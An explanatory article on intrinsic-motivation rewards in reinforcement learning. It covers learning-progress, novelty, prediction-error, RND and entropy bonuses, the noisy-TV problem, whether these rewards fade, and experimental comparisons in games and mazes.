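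Colas and colleagues saw this happen in one run. After about 80,000 episodes, the agent's success at picking and placing dropped while it was training on other modules. The absolute value of its measured progress on that module rose, and the agent went back to practising it. In a separate test, they shifted the position at which the agent perceived one of the cubes. Agents using absolute progress regained 95% of their earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for agents that picked modules at random.

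Learning progress in CURIOUS only affects what the agent practises. The agent uses it to choose which module to attempt next and which to train on when reusing stored experience. The reward that trains the policy is 0 when the arm meets its goal and −1 when it does not. This reward stays the same after mastery, so on the thousandth attempt at stacking cubes, the reward for success is still 1 higher than for failure. The policy also receives the goal as part of its input and is trained to reach whatever goal it receives.

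With γ-Progress and LPM, progress is the reward that trains the controller or policy, so when progress fades, training no longer reinforces the behaviour that produced it. In CURIOUS, by contrast, the agent practises a skill less as progress fades, but it is still rewarded for succeeding at it. Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity is closer to γ-Progress and LPM, because expected progress directly determines each action. The version that Oudeyer and colleagues tested, however, looked only one step ahead.

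Only relative progress matters in CURIOUS, as with the interest scores of Kobelrausch and colleagues' wheeled robot, so the agent keeps practising however small its progress becomes. If every module's progress were exactly zero, the formula would divide zero by zero, and the designer would need a separate rule for what the agent does next.

### Tasks that the learner solves sometimes

Measuring progress requires repeated tests over time. A method that needs less testing is to look for tasks that the learner currently solves some of the time. If $p$ is the probability of success, one way to score a task is $p(1-p)$, which is zero when the learner always fails or always succeeds and highest, at 0.25, when it succeeds half the time. This score is also the variance of a result scored 0 or 1. The variance matters because reinforcement learning often compares several attempts at the same task,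 and if they all succeed or all fail, there is no difference to learn from.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. A single model acts as both proposer and solver. As proposer, it writes short programming puzzles, such as a program and an input whose output the solver must predict. The computer runs the program to find the correct answer. As solver, the model attempts the puzzle and earns a reward of 1 if it is right. Training adjusts the model based on the results of both roles.

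The proposer's reward for a valid task depends on the solver's success rate $\bar r$, which the program estimates from eight attempts:

$$r_{propose} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Zhao and colleagues say that this formula rewards moderately difficult tasks the most. It gives its highest reward, 0.875, when the solver succeeds only once in eight attempts, but very hard tasks usually produce no successes and earn nothing. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the average reward is $(1-p) - (1-p)^8$, which peaks when $p$ is about 26%.

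| True success rate | $p(1-p)$ | Average proposer reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The reward fades as the solver masters each task, and the proposer earns nothing for a task that the solver always gets right. If the solver improves from solving a type of task 25% of the time to 90%, the proposer's average reward for it drops from 0.65 to 0.10, and training then favours proposing something harder. Because the supply of possible programs is effectively unlimited, the proposer has a continuing incentive to invent new tasks. Zhao and colleagues write that the process "can be repeated indefinitely", but their runs lasted 500 training steps, too short to test that.

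(The incentive mattered only moderately in their experiments. When they trained the solver but left the proposer untrained, the average score on coding and mathematics tests fell from 46.8 to 45.4.)

Rescaling can also offset the fading of the reward, as it can with Burda and colleagues' bonus. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward for each role and type of task, then divides by the standard deviation, so cutting every proposal's reward to a tenth would not affect training.

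A proposer can keep earning reward for intermediate success even when the solver makes no progress. If the solver guesses the answer to a yes-or-no puzzle, it will be right half the time, and the proposer will keep earning about 0.5 for that puzzle. This is the noisy-TV problem for task proposers. Zhao and colleagues block the most obvious cases by banning Python's random-number module and running each program twice to check that the outputs match. But a program can follow fixed rules and still be too complicated for the solver to predict. On a yes-or-no puzzle of this kind, a learning-progress measure would fall to zero, while $p(1-p)$ would stay at its maximum.

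### Where the fading fails

Noisy estimates can keep measured progress from reaching zero. Suppose an agent like CURIOUS succeeds at some task exactly half the time and is not improving. If it compares two sets of 100 tests, chance alone makes the success rates differ by about 0.06 on average. Signed progress would average out to zero over many comparisons, but absolute progress would not, so the agent would keep practising a task it is stuck on. A task that it always passes or always fails has no such variation, so absolute progress favours stalled, half-learned skills over mastered ones.

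Signed progress has a similar problem when an agent picks the largest of many estimates. If the estimates for ten mastered regions vary randomly around zero, the highest will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above zero. Averaging over longer periods reduces this variation but delays the agent's response to changes. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that their moving averages can leave an agent practising modules it has already mastered and make it slow to notice modules that have become learnable.

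Forgetting can restart a reward that had run out. Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and then recovers to 0.9. A reward for signed progress gives −0.5 and then +0.5, which sum to zero. With discounting, the total is slightly negative because the loss comes first. A reward that counts only improvements gives 0.5, and a reward for the absolute value of progress gives 1. Under either of the last two rewards, an agent could earn an unlimited total by repeatedly losing and regaining one skill.

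CURIOUS gives its policy no incentive to forget a goal and relearn it, because the policy earns nothing for progress and loses reward whenever it fails at a goal. The forgetting that Colas and colleagues observed was a side effect of training on other modules.

Even signed progress can reward an agent repeatedly for learning the same thing, if the agent forgets it while not being tested on it. With γ-Progress, for example, the model's predictions for one ball may get worse while the agent watches another. If the agent stays away from the first ball for several thousand updates, the old model drifts towards the new one and loses the same knowledge. Both models then predict badly when the agent looks back, so the agent isn't penalized for the decline. The new model relearns faster than the old one, and the agent earns reward for the same material again. An agent could keep earning reward this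 way by alternating between two things that its model cannot retain at once.

A designer can prevent much of this by limiting forgetting. Oudeyer and colleagues gave each region its own predictor partly so that training in one region could not damage predictions in another. Their predictors also looked up the most similar stored experiences, which stay in memory. Kim and colleagues trained their model on a store of past experience, which should slow forgetting as long as the store still includes the older material.

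Log error causes a different failure. In a predictable world, LPM's total reward has no limit, so it can keep growing after the model is accurate enough for any practical purpose. In the digit experiment, the reward for the fully predictable image still reached about zero within 150 steps, presumably because the network had stopped improving noticeably. A better network or a longer training run could change when this happens. One remedy is to add a small constant to the error before taking the logarithm. With a constant of 0.001, an item whose MSE starts at 1 can earn at most about 6.9 in total, provided the model does not forget it, and improvements far below 0.001 earn almost nothing.

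## How novelty and coverage rewards work and whether they stop

A learning-progress reward compares an agent's performance with its own earlier performance. A novelty bonus compares the agent's current state with states it has already visited, and a coverage reward depends on how evenly the agent spreads its visits. Whether these rewards stop depends partly on the world, so it helps to consider each one in a finite world that never changes, a world with a noisy TV, and a world that keeps producing new states.

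### Counting visits

The simplest novelty bonus is $1/n$ or $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit to a state, counted over the agent's whole lifetime. In a finite, fixed world, this bonus approaches zero in every state.

Counting only works if states repeat, though. Two screens of a video game rarely match in every pixel, so most counts would stay at 1 and the bonus would hardly ever fall. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describes a common workaround, the pseudo-count. It relies on a density model, which estimates how probable each state is, given everything the agent has seen. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the model gives a state now, and $\rho'$ the probability it would give after one more sighting. A plain tally of $\hat N$ visits to this state out of $\hat n$ in total would give $\rho = \hat N/\hat n$ and $\rho' = (\hat N+1)/(\hat n+1)$. Solving for $\hat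 N$ gives

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

The pseudo-count is about 1 if one more sighting of a state would raise its probability from 0.01 to 0.0198, and about 50 if it would raise the probability only from 0.5 to 0.505. The bonus is $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$, where $\hat N$ is the pseudo-count. A state the agent has never visited can still have a high pseudo-count if it resembles familiar ones.

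This bonus is closely related to learning progress. The rise in log-probability, $\log\rho' - \log\rho$, measures how much the density model would learn from one more visit to a state, and when the rise is small, the bonus is roughly its square root. The bonus therefore fades much more slowly than the rise does. By this approximation, 10,000 visits to one state raise its log-probability by a total of about 9.8 but give a total bonus of about 199.

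The television with a single random pixel has only two pictures. After 20,000 steps in front of it, an agent has seen each picture about 10,000 times and its count bonus has fallen to 0.01, although its squared prediction error is still 0.25. A screen with 100 such pixels has about $10^{30}$ pictures, and an agent that counts exact pictures will never see them all.

The designer's choice of what to count matters just as much when the world keeps changing. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, trained agents to cross a small dungeon whose map could change with every episode. When the lifelong bonus counted the agent's coordinates, it faded even on new maps, because the agent had already stood at the same coordinates on earlier ones. When it counted the game's text messages, the agent solved the task even with an endless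 supply of maps. A novelty bonus can also last indefinitely in a single room if it counts something that keeps changing, such as the view under a flickering light.

### Prediction error as a reward

Schmidhuber's first curiosity scheme paid for prediction error, and many later systems do the same with larger networks. A well-known one is the Intrinsic Curiosity Module of Pathak and colleagues, which Yuan sets out in detail. It predicts a short list of features of the next observation instead of every pixel, and its reward is

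$$r_i = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

where $\phi$ gives the actual features, $\hat\phi$ the predicted ones, and $\eta$ sets the scale. To find useful features, the program trains a network to work out which action the agent took from the features before and after it. Passing clouds do not help with this, so the features have no reason to include them.

Like Schmidhuber's reward, this one fades in a fixed world that the model can learn. The features also offer some protection against a television that plays by itself. A television that the agent controls with a remote is harder to filter out, because the agent's own actions cause the noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* includes a simulated car task in which one action freezes the car and replaces its readings with random numbers. An agent with this kind of curiosity covered 13% of the task's states, compared with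 91% without the noise.

Randomness can also come from the controls. Burda and colleagues made their games repeat the agent's previous action at random, so an agent near a doorway could not predict whether its next step would take it through. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation ended up moving back and forth between two rooms.

Yuan also describes a reward that divides the prediction error by $c\,t$, where $t$ is the time step and $c$ is a constant. With $c = 1$, a television with a constant error of 0.25 yields a total reward of only about 3.6 over a million steps. But this reward shrinks as time passes, whatever the agent has learned. An agent that first enters an unfamiliar room at step 1,000,000, with an error of 1, receives a reward of only 0.000001.

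### Random Network Distillation

Burda and colleagues' own bonus, Random Network Distillation (RND), avoids predicting the future at all. One network, the target $f$, starts with random parameters and never changes. It turns each observation $x$ into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor $\hat f$, trains on the agent's observations to produce the same numbers, and the bonus is its remaining error:

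$$r_i = \lVert \hat f(x) - f(x)\rVert^2$$

A neural network usually makes smaller errors on inputs like those in its training data, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar observation, even though the numbers being predicted have no meaning. Burda and colleagues checked this with handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many images of zeros and a varying number of images of a second digit, then measured its error on unseen images of the second digit. The error was smaller when the predictor had trained on more examples of that digit.

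(In principle, a very good learning algorithm could find a predictor that copies the target on every possible input. The bonus would then vanish everywhere, including places the agent had never been. Burda and colleagues found that standard training methods did not generalise this far.)

The RND bonus therefore fades in a finite, fixed world, much as a count bonus does. Burda and colleagues write that the intrinsic reward "disappears over time", and they controlled how quickly by limiting the predictor's training. When they ran more copies of the game in parallel, they trained the predictor on only part of the extra experience. With 1,024 copies, the predictor trained on about one observation in 32. Training it on everything would have made the bonus fade sooner relative to the policy's training.

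The bonus fades unevenly. Burda and colleagues noticed that once an agent had collected all the game rewards it could reliably get, it often turned to dangerous behavior, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. They suggest that such moments are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience, which would keep the bonus for them high.

*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) finds that different states start with different bonuses before any training, and that after long training the bonus is a poor guide to how often the agent has visited each state. It proposes drawing the targets from a random distribution instead of using one fixed target. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) also samples its targets, using a normal distribution so that the bonus's convergence can be analysed. A simple case shows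 why sampling might help. If the predictor's output for a state were the average of $n$ independent samples with variance $\sigma^2$, its typical distance from the true mean would be $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which falls exactly as a count bonus does. But this analysis treats different states as independent, and real networks give similar outputs for similar states.

RND only partly solves the noisy-TV problem. The target always gives the same output for the same picture, so the prediction task contains no randomness, but every burst of static is a new picture. In *Beyond Surprise*, Le, Do and colleagues (2024) tested RND in a 3D maze where the agent could watch white noise at any time. Among the moments they compared, which included seeing the red box the agent was supposed to find, RND gave the highest reward for the noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* acknowledges that such methods can eventually learn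 to ignore noise, but only after a great deal of data.

### Why engineers wanted a reward that lasts

Yuan lists "vanishing intrinsic rewards" as a defect of both novelty bonuses and prediction-error rewards. Once the reward decays to zero, the agent has no further incentive to explore.

A fading bonus would be harmless if the agent had already found everything worth finding. In *Never Give Up*, Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) accept that fading is sensible in principle, since the aim is to score well on the task, but they object that the bonus can run out at a state before the agent has learned what lies beyond it. Suppose an agent visits a room a thousand times and dies each time at the far door. The room is now familiar, so the bonus no longer draws the agent back, even if the rest of the game is behind that door. To prevent this, an engineer has to match the speed at which the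 bonus fades to the speed at which the policy learns, which Badia and colleagues consider delicate.

Another reason to prefer a novelty bonus that fades is that it eventually stops affecting which policies are optimal for the task. Yuan cites a theorem that adding a reward of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ never changes which policies are optimal, where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state, $s$ is the current state and $s'$ is the next one. Novelty bonuses generally do not have this form, so they can change the optimal policy, and a bonus that lasts can distort the task for as long as training continues.

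### Novelty that restarts with each episode

According to the survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Stanton and Clune were the first to distinguish novelty across all of training from novelty within an episode. An episodic bonus based on visit counts returns to full strength at the start of each episode because the counts reset, even in a finite, fixed world.

Exact counts fail here for the same reason as before, so a method called E3B, which Henaff and colleagues describe, uses features instead:

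$$r_i = v_t^\top C^{-1} v_t, \qquad C = \lambda I + \sum_{j} v_j v_j^\top$$

Here $v_t$ is the feature vector for the current state, and the sum runs over the earlier steps $j$ of the same episode. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small positive constant that ensures that the matrix can be inverted. The bonus is large when the feature vector points in a direction that earlier steps covered poorly. If each state has its own feature, the formula reduces to $1/(n+\lambda)$, where $n$ is the number of earlier visits to the current state in the episode.

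An episodic bonus does not fade from one episode to the next, so an agent can get stuck repeating the same behavior. Henaff and colleagues describe a case with several corridors, only one of which has a reward at the end, and an episode just long enough to walk down one of them. Every corridor offers the same episodic novelty, so the agent has no reason to switch, and with $M$ corridors its chance of settling on the right one is $1/M$. A lifelong bonus runs out in the first corridor, so the agent moves on to another.

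Designers therefore often combine the two, and the way they do it determines whether the reward lasts. NovelD, another method in Henaff and colleagues' comparison, multiplies them:

$$r_i = \max\{b(s_{t+1}) - c\,b(s_t),\,0\}\times\mathbb{1}[\text{first visit this episode}]$$

Here $b$ is the RND bonus, $c$ is a constant, and the last factor is 1 on a first visit and 0 otherwise. The agent earns the most when it moves from a familiar state to an unfamiliar one. Once the RND bonus has faded everywhere, the first factor is zero, so starting a new episode does not restore the reward. If the episodic bonus were added to the lifelong one instead of multiplied by it, the episodic part would remain.

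### RIDE and Never Give Up

Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, built their reward for worlds that the program generates afresh in each episode. They argue that a count bonus gives poor guidance there, because irrelevant details such as wall texture make almost every state look new. RIDE instead pays for the change that an action brings about:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\rVert}{\sqrt{N_{ep}(s_{t+1})}}$$

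The numerator of RIDE's reward resembles the error in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, and the features come from the same kind of training. The module's error is the distance between a prediction and what happened, so it shrinks as predictions improve. RIDE uses the distance between two states that both occurred, and an action such as opening a door changes the scene just as much after the agent has learned exactly what will happen.

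The denominator reduces the reward an agent can collect by repeatedly doing and undoing one action. If every change has size 1, an agent that alternates between two states for 200 steps earns about 37, compared with 200 for an agent that reaches 200 different states.

In the original design, $N_{ep}$ counts visits within the current episode, so the reward wanes with repeated visits only until the episode ends. Raileanu and Rocktäschel report that the reward does not diminish over training, which they present as an advantage over earlier methods. Lintunen and colleagues instead write the formula with a general visit count and describe the reward as waning the more often the agent perceives a situation.

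Never Give Up keeps both kinds of novelty but prevents the lifelong part from switching off the episodic part. Its reward is

$$r_i = r_{episodic}\times\min\{\max\{\alpha,1\},5\}, \qquad \alpha = 1+\frac{\text{err}-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where err is the RND error for the current observation, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the running mean and standard deviation of that error. An observation whose error is two standard deviations above the mean has $\alpha = 3$, which triples its episodic bonus. An observation with below-average error has $\alpha$ below 1, but the formula raises it back to 1. Lifelong novelty can thus multiply the episodic bonus by up to 5 and can never reduce it. Badia and colleagues expect the extra multiplier to disappear over time, leaving the plain episodic bonus.

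The program computes that episodic bonus from a memory, which it empties at the start of each episode. It finds the $k$ stored states most similar to the current one and scores each for similarity, from nearly 0 for a distant state to 1 for an identical one. The bonus is

$$r_{episodic} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{sum of the } k \text{ similarity scores}}+0.001}$$

The sum cannot exceed $k$, so by this formula the reward never reaches zero, even for an agent that stays in one spot for a whole episode. With $k = 10$, that agent still receives at least 0.32 per step, compared with about 10 for reaching a state at a typical distance from its ten neighbours.

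Badia and colleagues note that because the reward "does not vanish over time", it will always partly drive the learned policy, and engineers cannot easily turn the exploring off. They therefore trained up to 32 policies in one network, each with its own weight $\beta$ on the intrinsic reward, from 0 to 0.3. To get the best task score, an engineer runs the policy with $\beta = 0$. The agent learned to play Pong reliably with separate policies but failed to learn it with a single exploring policy. Badia and colleagues would have liked the agent to stop exploring by itself once exploration was no longer useful, but left this to future work because it would bring back the problem of calibration.

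Never Give Up also needs features that leave out noise. Badia and colleagues tested this in a maze whose wall tiles changed colour at random on every step. With 100 tiles and five colours, the same maze could appear in about $10^{70}$ ways. Agents with untrained features and agents with RND alone learned to avoid the walls, because touching one ended the episode. They could still earn novelty rewards by stepping back and forth. With trained features, the agent explored each branch to its end before turning back. Sources that aren't random can also provide endless novelty. Badia and colleagues suspect that the on-screen timer in the game Pitfall! had a similar effect, because it made every moment in a room look new.

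### State entropy

A count bonus depends on how many times the agent has visited a state, which can only grow, while entropy depends on each state's share of visits, which can stay the same forever. One way to turn entropy into a reward for single steps is to give the agent $-\log p(s)$ when it visits state $s$, where $p(s)$ is that state's share of visits. The average of this reward over all visits is the entropy.

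This reward stays at 4.6 per visit for an agent that visits 100 states equally often, because each state's share of the visits never changes. The reward for a state can fall only if the agent spends a larger share of its time there, which raises the reward for other states.

Yuan proposes a reward based on Rényi entropy, a family of measures that includes ordinary entropy as a limiting case:

$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i p_i^\alpha, \qquad \alpha>0,\ \alpha\neq1$$

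This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in Never Give Up. Low values of $\alpha$ give more credit for rare states. If an agent makes 99% of its visits to one state and 1% to another, ordinary entropy is 0.056, while Rényi entropy with $\alpha = 0.5$ is 0.18. For $K$ equally visited states, both equal $\log K$, so changing $\alpha$ does not make the reward run out. Yuan wants the reward to last and recommends the method for its "sustainable exploration incentives".

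The table compares the rewards in all three worlds, assuming that the designer pays the level of entropy and not its change.

| Reward | Finite, fixed world | Noisy TV | Endless new states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong count | fades to zero | lasts while pictures are new | pays for new states, fades on old ones |
| Prediction error | fades if the model can learn the world | lasts unless the features omit the noise | pays until the model can predict new states too |
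| RND | fades, unevenly | fades slowly, if at all | pays until new states resemble old ones |
| Episodic novelty | returns every episode | lasts while pictures are new | keeps paying |
| RIDE | returns every episode | small if the features omit the noise | keeps paying |
| Never Give Up | returns every episode, never zero | little extra if the features omit the noise | keeps paying |
| State entropy | keeps paying | rises with the number of pictures | keeps paying, and its ceiling rises |

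### Rewarding only new kinds of surprise

Le and colleagues tried to make an agent stop seeking surprises that keep recurring. Ordinary prediction-error curiosity bases the reward only on the size of the error. Their method uses the pattern of the error, meaning the list of differences between the prediction and the observation, and rewards the agent only if that pattern is unfamiliar. They call this unfamiliarity "surprise novelty."

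The program needs two memories. One stores recent errors from the current episode and starts empty each time. The other is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, and it keeps training across episodes. The program combines the current error with the most relevant errors from the episode, passes the result $q$ to the autoencoder $W$, and pays the reconstruction error:

$$r_i = \lVert W(q) - q\rVert$$

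An error pattern that has repeated many times is easy to reconstruct and produces little reward. In a fixed, learnable world, the prediction errors also shrink towards zero, so the reward should fade.

White noise never produces the same error twice, so remembering past errors would not be enough. Le and colleagues conjecture that the autoencoder learns to copy patternless input to its output, which would also make the reconstruction error small. In their maze with the portable television, adding this memory to RND lowered the reward for watching noise, and the agent watched it less. But moments spent watching noise still earned the highest reward of all those they compared.

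An autoencoder that copied every input perfectly would give no reward for any surprise, even a useful one. The agent may also still be able to reduce an error that has become familiar. If the autoencoder learns the pattern of the agent's errors before the agent learns to avoid them, the reward fades while there is still something to learn, whereas a learning-progress reward would reward the agent as its errors diminished.

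## What fading rewards cost in exploration

A training system can measure progress on a task only after the agent has practised it and begun to improve. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to collect items in the video game Minecraft and measured its progress on each item by the change in its success rate. They give the example of a success rate estimated from 200 attempts. If an agent succeeds at a task once in a thousand attempts, there is an 82% chance that 200 attempts include no successes. Its measured progress is then zero, the same as for an impossible task.

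A short gap between the two measurements makes the estimate noisy, and a long one makes it out of date. Kanitscheider and colleagues show that the expected error is lowest somewhere in between.

A learning-progress reward may also fade before the agent has found something valuable, a problem Badia and colleagues criticised in lifelong novelty bonuses. Suppose a room has a door that the agent opens by accident on one visit in 10,000. If the agent stops going there after 1,000 visits, it has had about a 10% chance of opening the door, compared with 63% after 10,000 visits. A progress reward gives the agent nothing for returning to a room it can already predict, but an episodic novelty bonus could keep bringing it back.

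The agent could have spent those extra 9,000 visits elsewhere. Kanitscheider and colleagues imagine a chain of tasks in which mastering each one makes only the next one learnable. With 100 tasks, an agent that practises them all equally spends 99 of every 100 attempts on tasks it has already mastered or can't yet learn. Noise wastes time in the same way. Whether fading helps or hurts therefore depends on how much of the world is noise or familiar material, and how much is valuable but hard to reach.

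### Exploring with and without noise

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* compares Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), which rewards a fall in the logarithm of prediction error, with several other methods. One is the Aleatoric Mapping Agent (AMA), which estimates how noisy each outcome is and subtracts that from the prediction error. In the test with handwritten digits, AMA's reward took about 400 steps to reach zero, compared with about 150 for LPM's. Until then, AMA rewarded the predictable and random transitions differently, and for a time it rewarded the random one more. Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance (EDT) continued to give a higher reward for the random transition.

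Fading early is an advantage in this test, but the test contains nothing further to discover. A reward fixed at zero from the start would have passed it perfectly. An experiment can show how much exploration is lost to fading only if it measures how much of a world the agent goes on to explore.

MountainCar is a simple control task in which the state is a car's position and speed. The experiment replaced the usual reward with three reward points placed at random and divided the possible states into 100 bins. It measured how many bins each agent visited, averaged over five runs. The noisy version added the action that freezes the car and scrambles its readings.

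| Method | Bins visited, no noise | Bins visited, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% |

The ensemble method trains several models and rewards the agent where their predictions disagree. It beat LPM by 14.7 percentage points without noise. With noise, LPM led by 6.0 points, but its results varied a lot between runs. If the spreads given in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* are standard deviations, the 14.7-point gap is about 3.5 times its standard error, while the 6.0-point gap is smaller than its standard error. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the ensemble beats LPM without noise than that LPM beats the ensemble with noise.

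The ensemble's reward can fade too, since its models' predictions converge as they learn the same predictable world. Comparing LPM with EDT and EME, which *Beyond Noisy-TVs* classes as episodic bonuses, is a better test of fading against lasting rewards. EDT rewards states that are far from those earlier in the episode, and EME rewards the distance between one state and the next. Without noise, EDT beat LPM by about 6 points and EME beat it by about 13. With noise, they trailed LPM by about 14 and 35 points, respectively. In this task, fading put LPM at a disadvantage without noise, but a much smaller one than the episodic methods had with noise.

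The loss in exploration almost disappears in a larger test. The agents explored a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 possible states, using only images as input. One noisy version had a wall of flickering pixels, and the other showed the agent a random photograph whenever it chose the idle action. LPM visited the most states in both, 1,434 with the flickering wall and 1,340 with the photographs.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* states in its text that LPM also had the highest coverage in the maze without noise, but a figure caption says EDT did, with 1,276 states. LPM's reported average of 1,347.6 states over the three versions of the maze supports the caption, since it implies that LPM visited about 1,269 states without noise, seven fewer than EDT. This gap is too small to matter. LPM visited 165 more states with the flickering wall than without it, although the wall gave it nothing to learn, so much smaller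 differences could easily be chance.

The researchers also tested three Atari games, each with and without random photographs. LPM had the highest score in four of the six cases. Adding the photographs lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and raised it by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME had the highest score in Space Invaders without the photographs, but its score fell to zero with them.

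Montezuma's Revenge is a harder test of whether a fading reward disappears too soon, because the game's own rewards are widely spaced. LPM reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* gives a figure of 50 million for RND in its text, and at least 40 million for the rival methods in a caption. A reimplementation of Never Give Up, whose episodic bonus doesn't fade, scored nothing in 50 million steps, but a short run of a reimplementation is weak evidence against the method.

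LPM's faded reward spiked only after the agent had entered a new part of the game, so something else, perhaps the randomness in its actions, must have brought it there. The reward then recovered without any intervention, so its fading in the old rooms did not stop the agent from exploring the new ones.

### Learning to predict what is worth predicting

Kim and colleagues tested γ-Progress, which compares the current world model with a slowly updated older one, in their virtual room of moving balls. The "Mixture" world offered four options: still, periodic, random and "animate", which covers behaviours such as chasing and peekaboo. In the "Noise" world, three of the four options were random. They repeated the experiment with eight animate behaviours and measured how well each agent's model predicted them at the end of training. The table gives this performance, measured as the inverse of the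 final error, relative to an agent that turned at random. A score of 2 means half the random agent's error, and a score below 1 means a larger error than the random agent's.

| Reward | Mixture world | Noise world |
|---|---|---|
| γ-Progress | 7.83 | 13.79 |
| δ-Progress | 2.20 | 2.46 |
| RND | 1.25 | 0.85 |
| Model disagreement | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 |

Noise explains much of the difference. Kim and colleagues count an agent as fixated on noise if it spends much less time on the animate behaviour, relative to the random ones, than an agent that turns at random. By this standard, prediction error led to fixation for all eight behaviours, disagreement for seven, RND for four and γ-Progress for none. Agents using γ-Progress typically watched the animate behaviour intensely early on, then watched it less as their predictions became accurate.

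δ-Progress is also a learning-progress reward, but here it compared the current model with the one from a single update earlier. The two were often too similar to give a useful reward, and for seven of the eight behaviours the agent showed no clear preference for anything. The poor result came from the way the designer measured progress. That makes it hard to draw conclusions about progress rewards in general from any one version, good or bad.

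The averages for γ-Progress are also uncertain, with standard errors of 3.57 and 5.29, and the detailed results come from the best five of ten runs. The agents received the positions of the balls directly instead of having to find them in an image. More importantly, each agent sat in the middle of a single room, and everything it could learn was a few turns away. The experiment measures the time a fading reward saves on noise and familiar material, but it can't show what an agent loses by giving up early, because there was nothing distant to find.

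Disagreement did best in MountainCar without noise but worse than random turning here, which is a good reason not to rank these rewards by a single experiment.

### Choosing what to practise

The evidence for learning progress is stronger when a training system uses it to choose tasks and leaves the reward for success unchanged. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) describes an early test in Minecraft with five tasks, ranging from a single room with a target to four rooms separated by lava and walls. An agent that trained only on the last task did not improve, and one that trained on an even mix learned slowly. Automatic task selection did about as well as a hand-written schedule.

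Kanitscheider and colleagues tried this on a much larger scale. Their agent had five minutes to obtain whichever of 107 Minecraft items it was assigned. Some, such as dirt, lie on the surface, while others require a long series of tools and materials. They counted an item as discovered if the agent obtained it in more than 5% of attempts.

| Training scheme | Items discovered |
|---|---|
| Even mix of tasks, no exploration bonus | 17 |
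| Even mix, fixed bonus | 43 |
| Even mix, bonus only for items not yet learned | about 70 |
| Tasks chosen by progress, bonus only for items not yet learned | 82 |

The two middle rows are close to a direct test of whether fading reduces performance. The fixed bonus was a form of episodic novelty. The agent earned 0.5 for the first copy of any item in an episode, 0.25 for the second and so on, whatever the program had asked for. This helped it discover new items, but it could also earn the bonus by gathering easy items it already knew how to get and neglect the difficult one it was supposed to find.

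The second version removed an item from the bonus once the agent obtained it on more than 10% of requests, and restored it if the success rate fell again. The reward therefore faded with competence and recovered with forgetting, and the number of items rose from 43 to about 70. (Kanitscheider and colleagues also raised the weight of the bonus from 0.05 to 0.5. They could do so because easy items no longer distracted the agent, but it means that the fading alone may not account for the whole gain.)

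Choosing tasks by progress brought the total to 82. The program measured progress as the difference between a fast and a slow running average of each task's success rate, giving extra weight to tasks with low success rates. It then devoted 90% of practice to roughly the top fifth of tasks. Selecting tasks of intermediate difficulty would have been simpler, but that method can keep choosing tasks the agent has already mastered. If only 20% of games start in a jungle, an agent that has perfectly learned to collect jungle planks still succeeds 20% of the time, so the task can still appear to be of intermediate difficulty.

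The measure of progress had to include losses as well as gains. When the program counted only gains, the agent discovered up to 79 items but repeatedly forgot many of them. Improving at one surface item led it to spend more time above ground, where it improved at other surface items and forgot how to mine. The program needed 1,000 to 2,000 training updates to register progress underground and let the agent recover. When the program also counted losses, it sent the agent back to fading skills before the agent lost them.

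Kanitscheider and colleagues show only one run of each scheme, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors. They report that results varied little between runs, and they describe the project as "partial work". The jump from 17 to 82 would remain even if runs varied a good deal, but the difference between 82 and 79 might not.

With thousands of tasks, even measuring progress can take too much computation. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to carry out written instructions in a text-based world where it could grasp objects, grow plants and feed animals. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible because the necessary objects were missing. Instead of regularly testing the agent on every goal, they trained a second version of the model to predict the agent's success from the wording of a goal, and measured progress by comparing its current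 prediction with an older one. Practice on one goal could then change the estimate for similar goals.

Over 500,000 episodes, only this method reached a 90% success rate in every category without human experts grouping the goals. A simpler progress measure that used expert-defined groups learned faster because it could set aside all the impossible goals at once.

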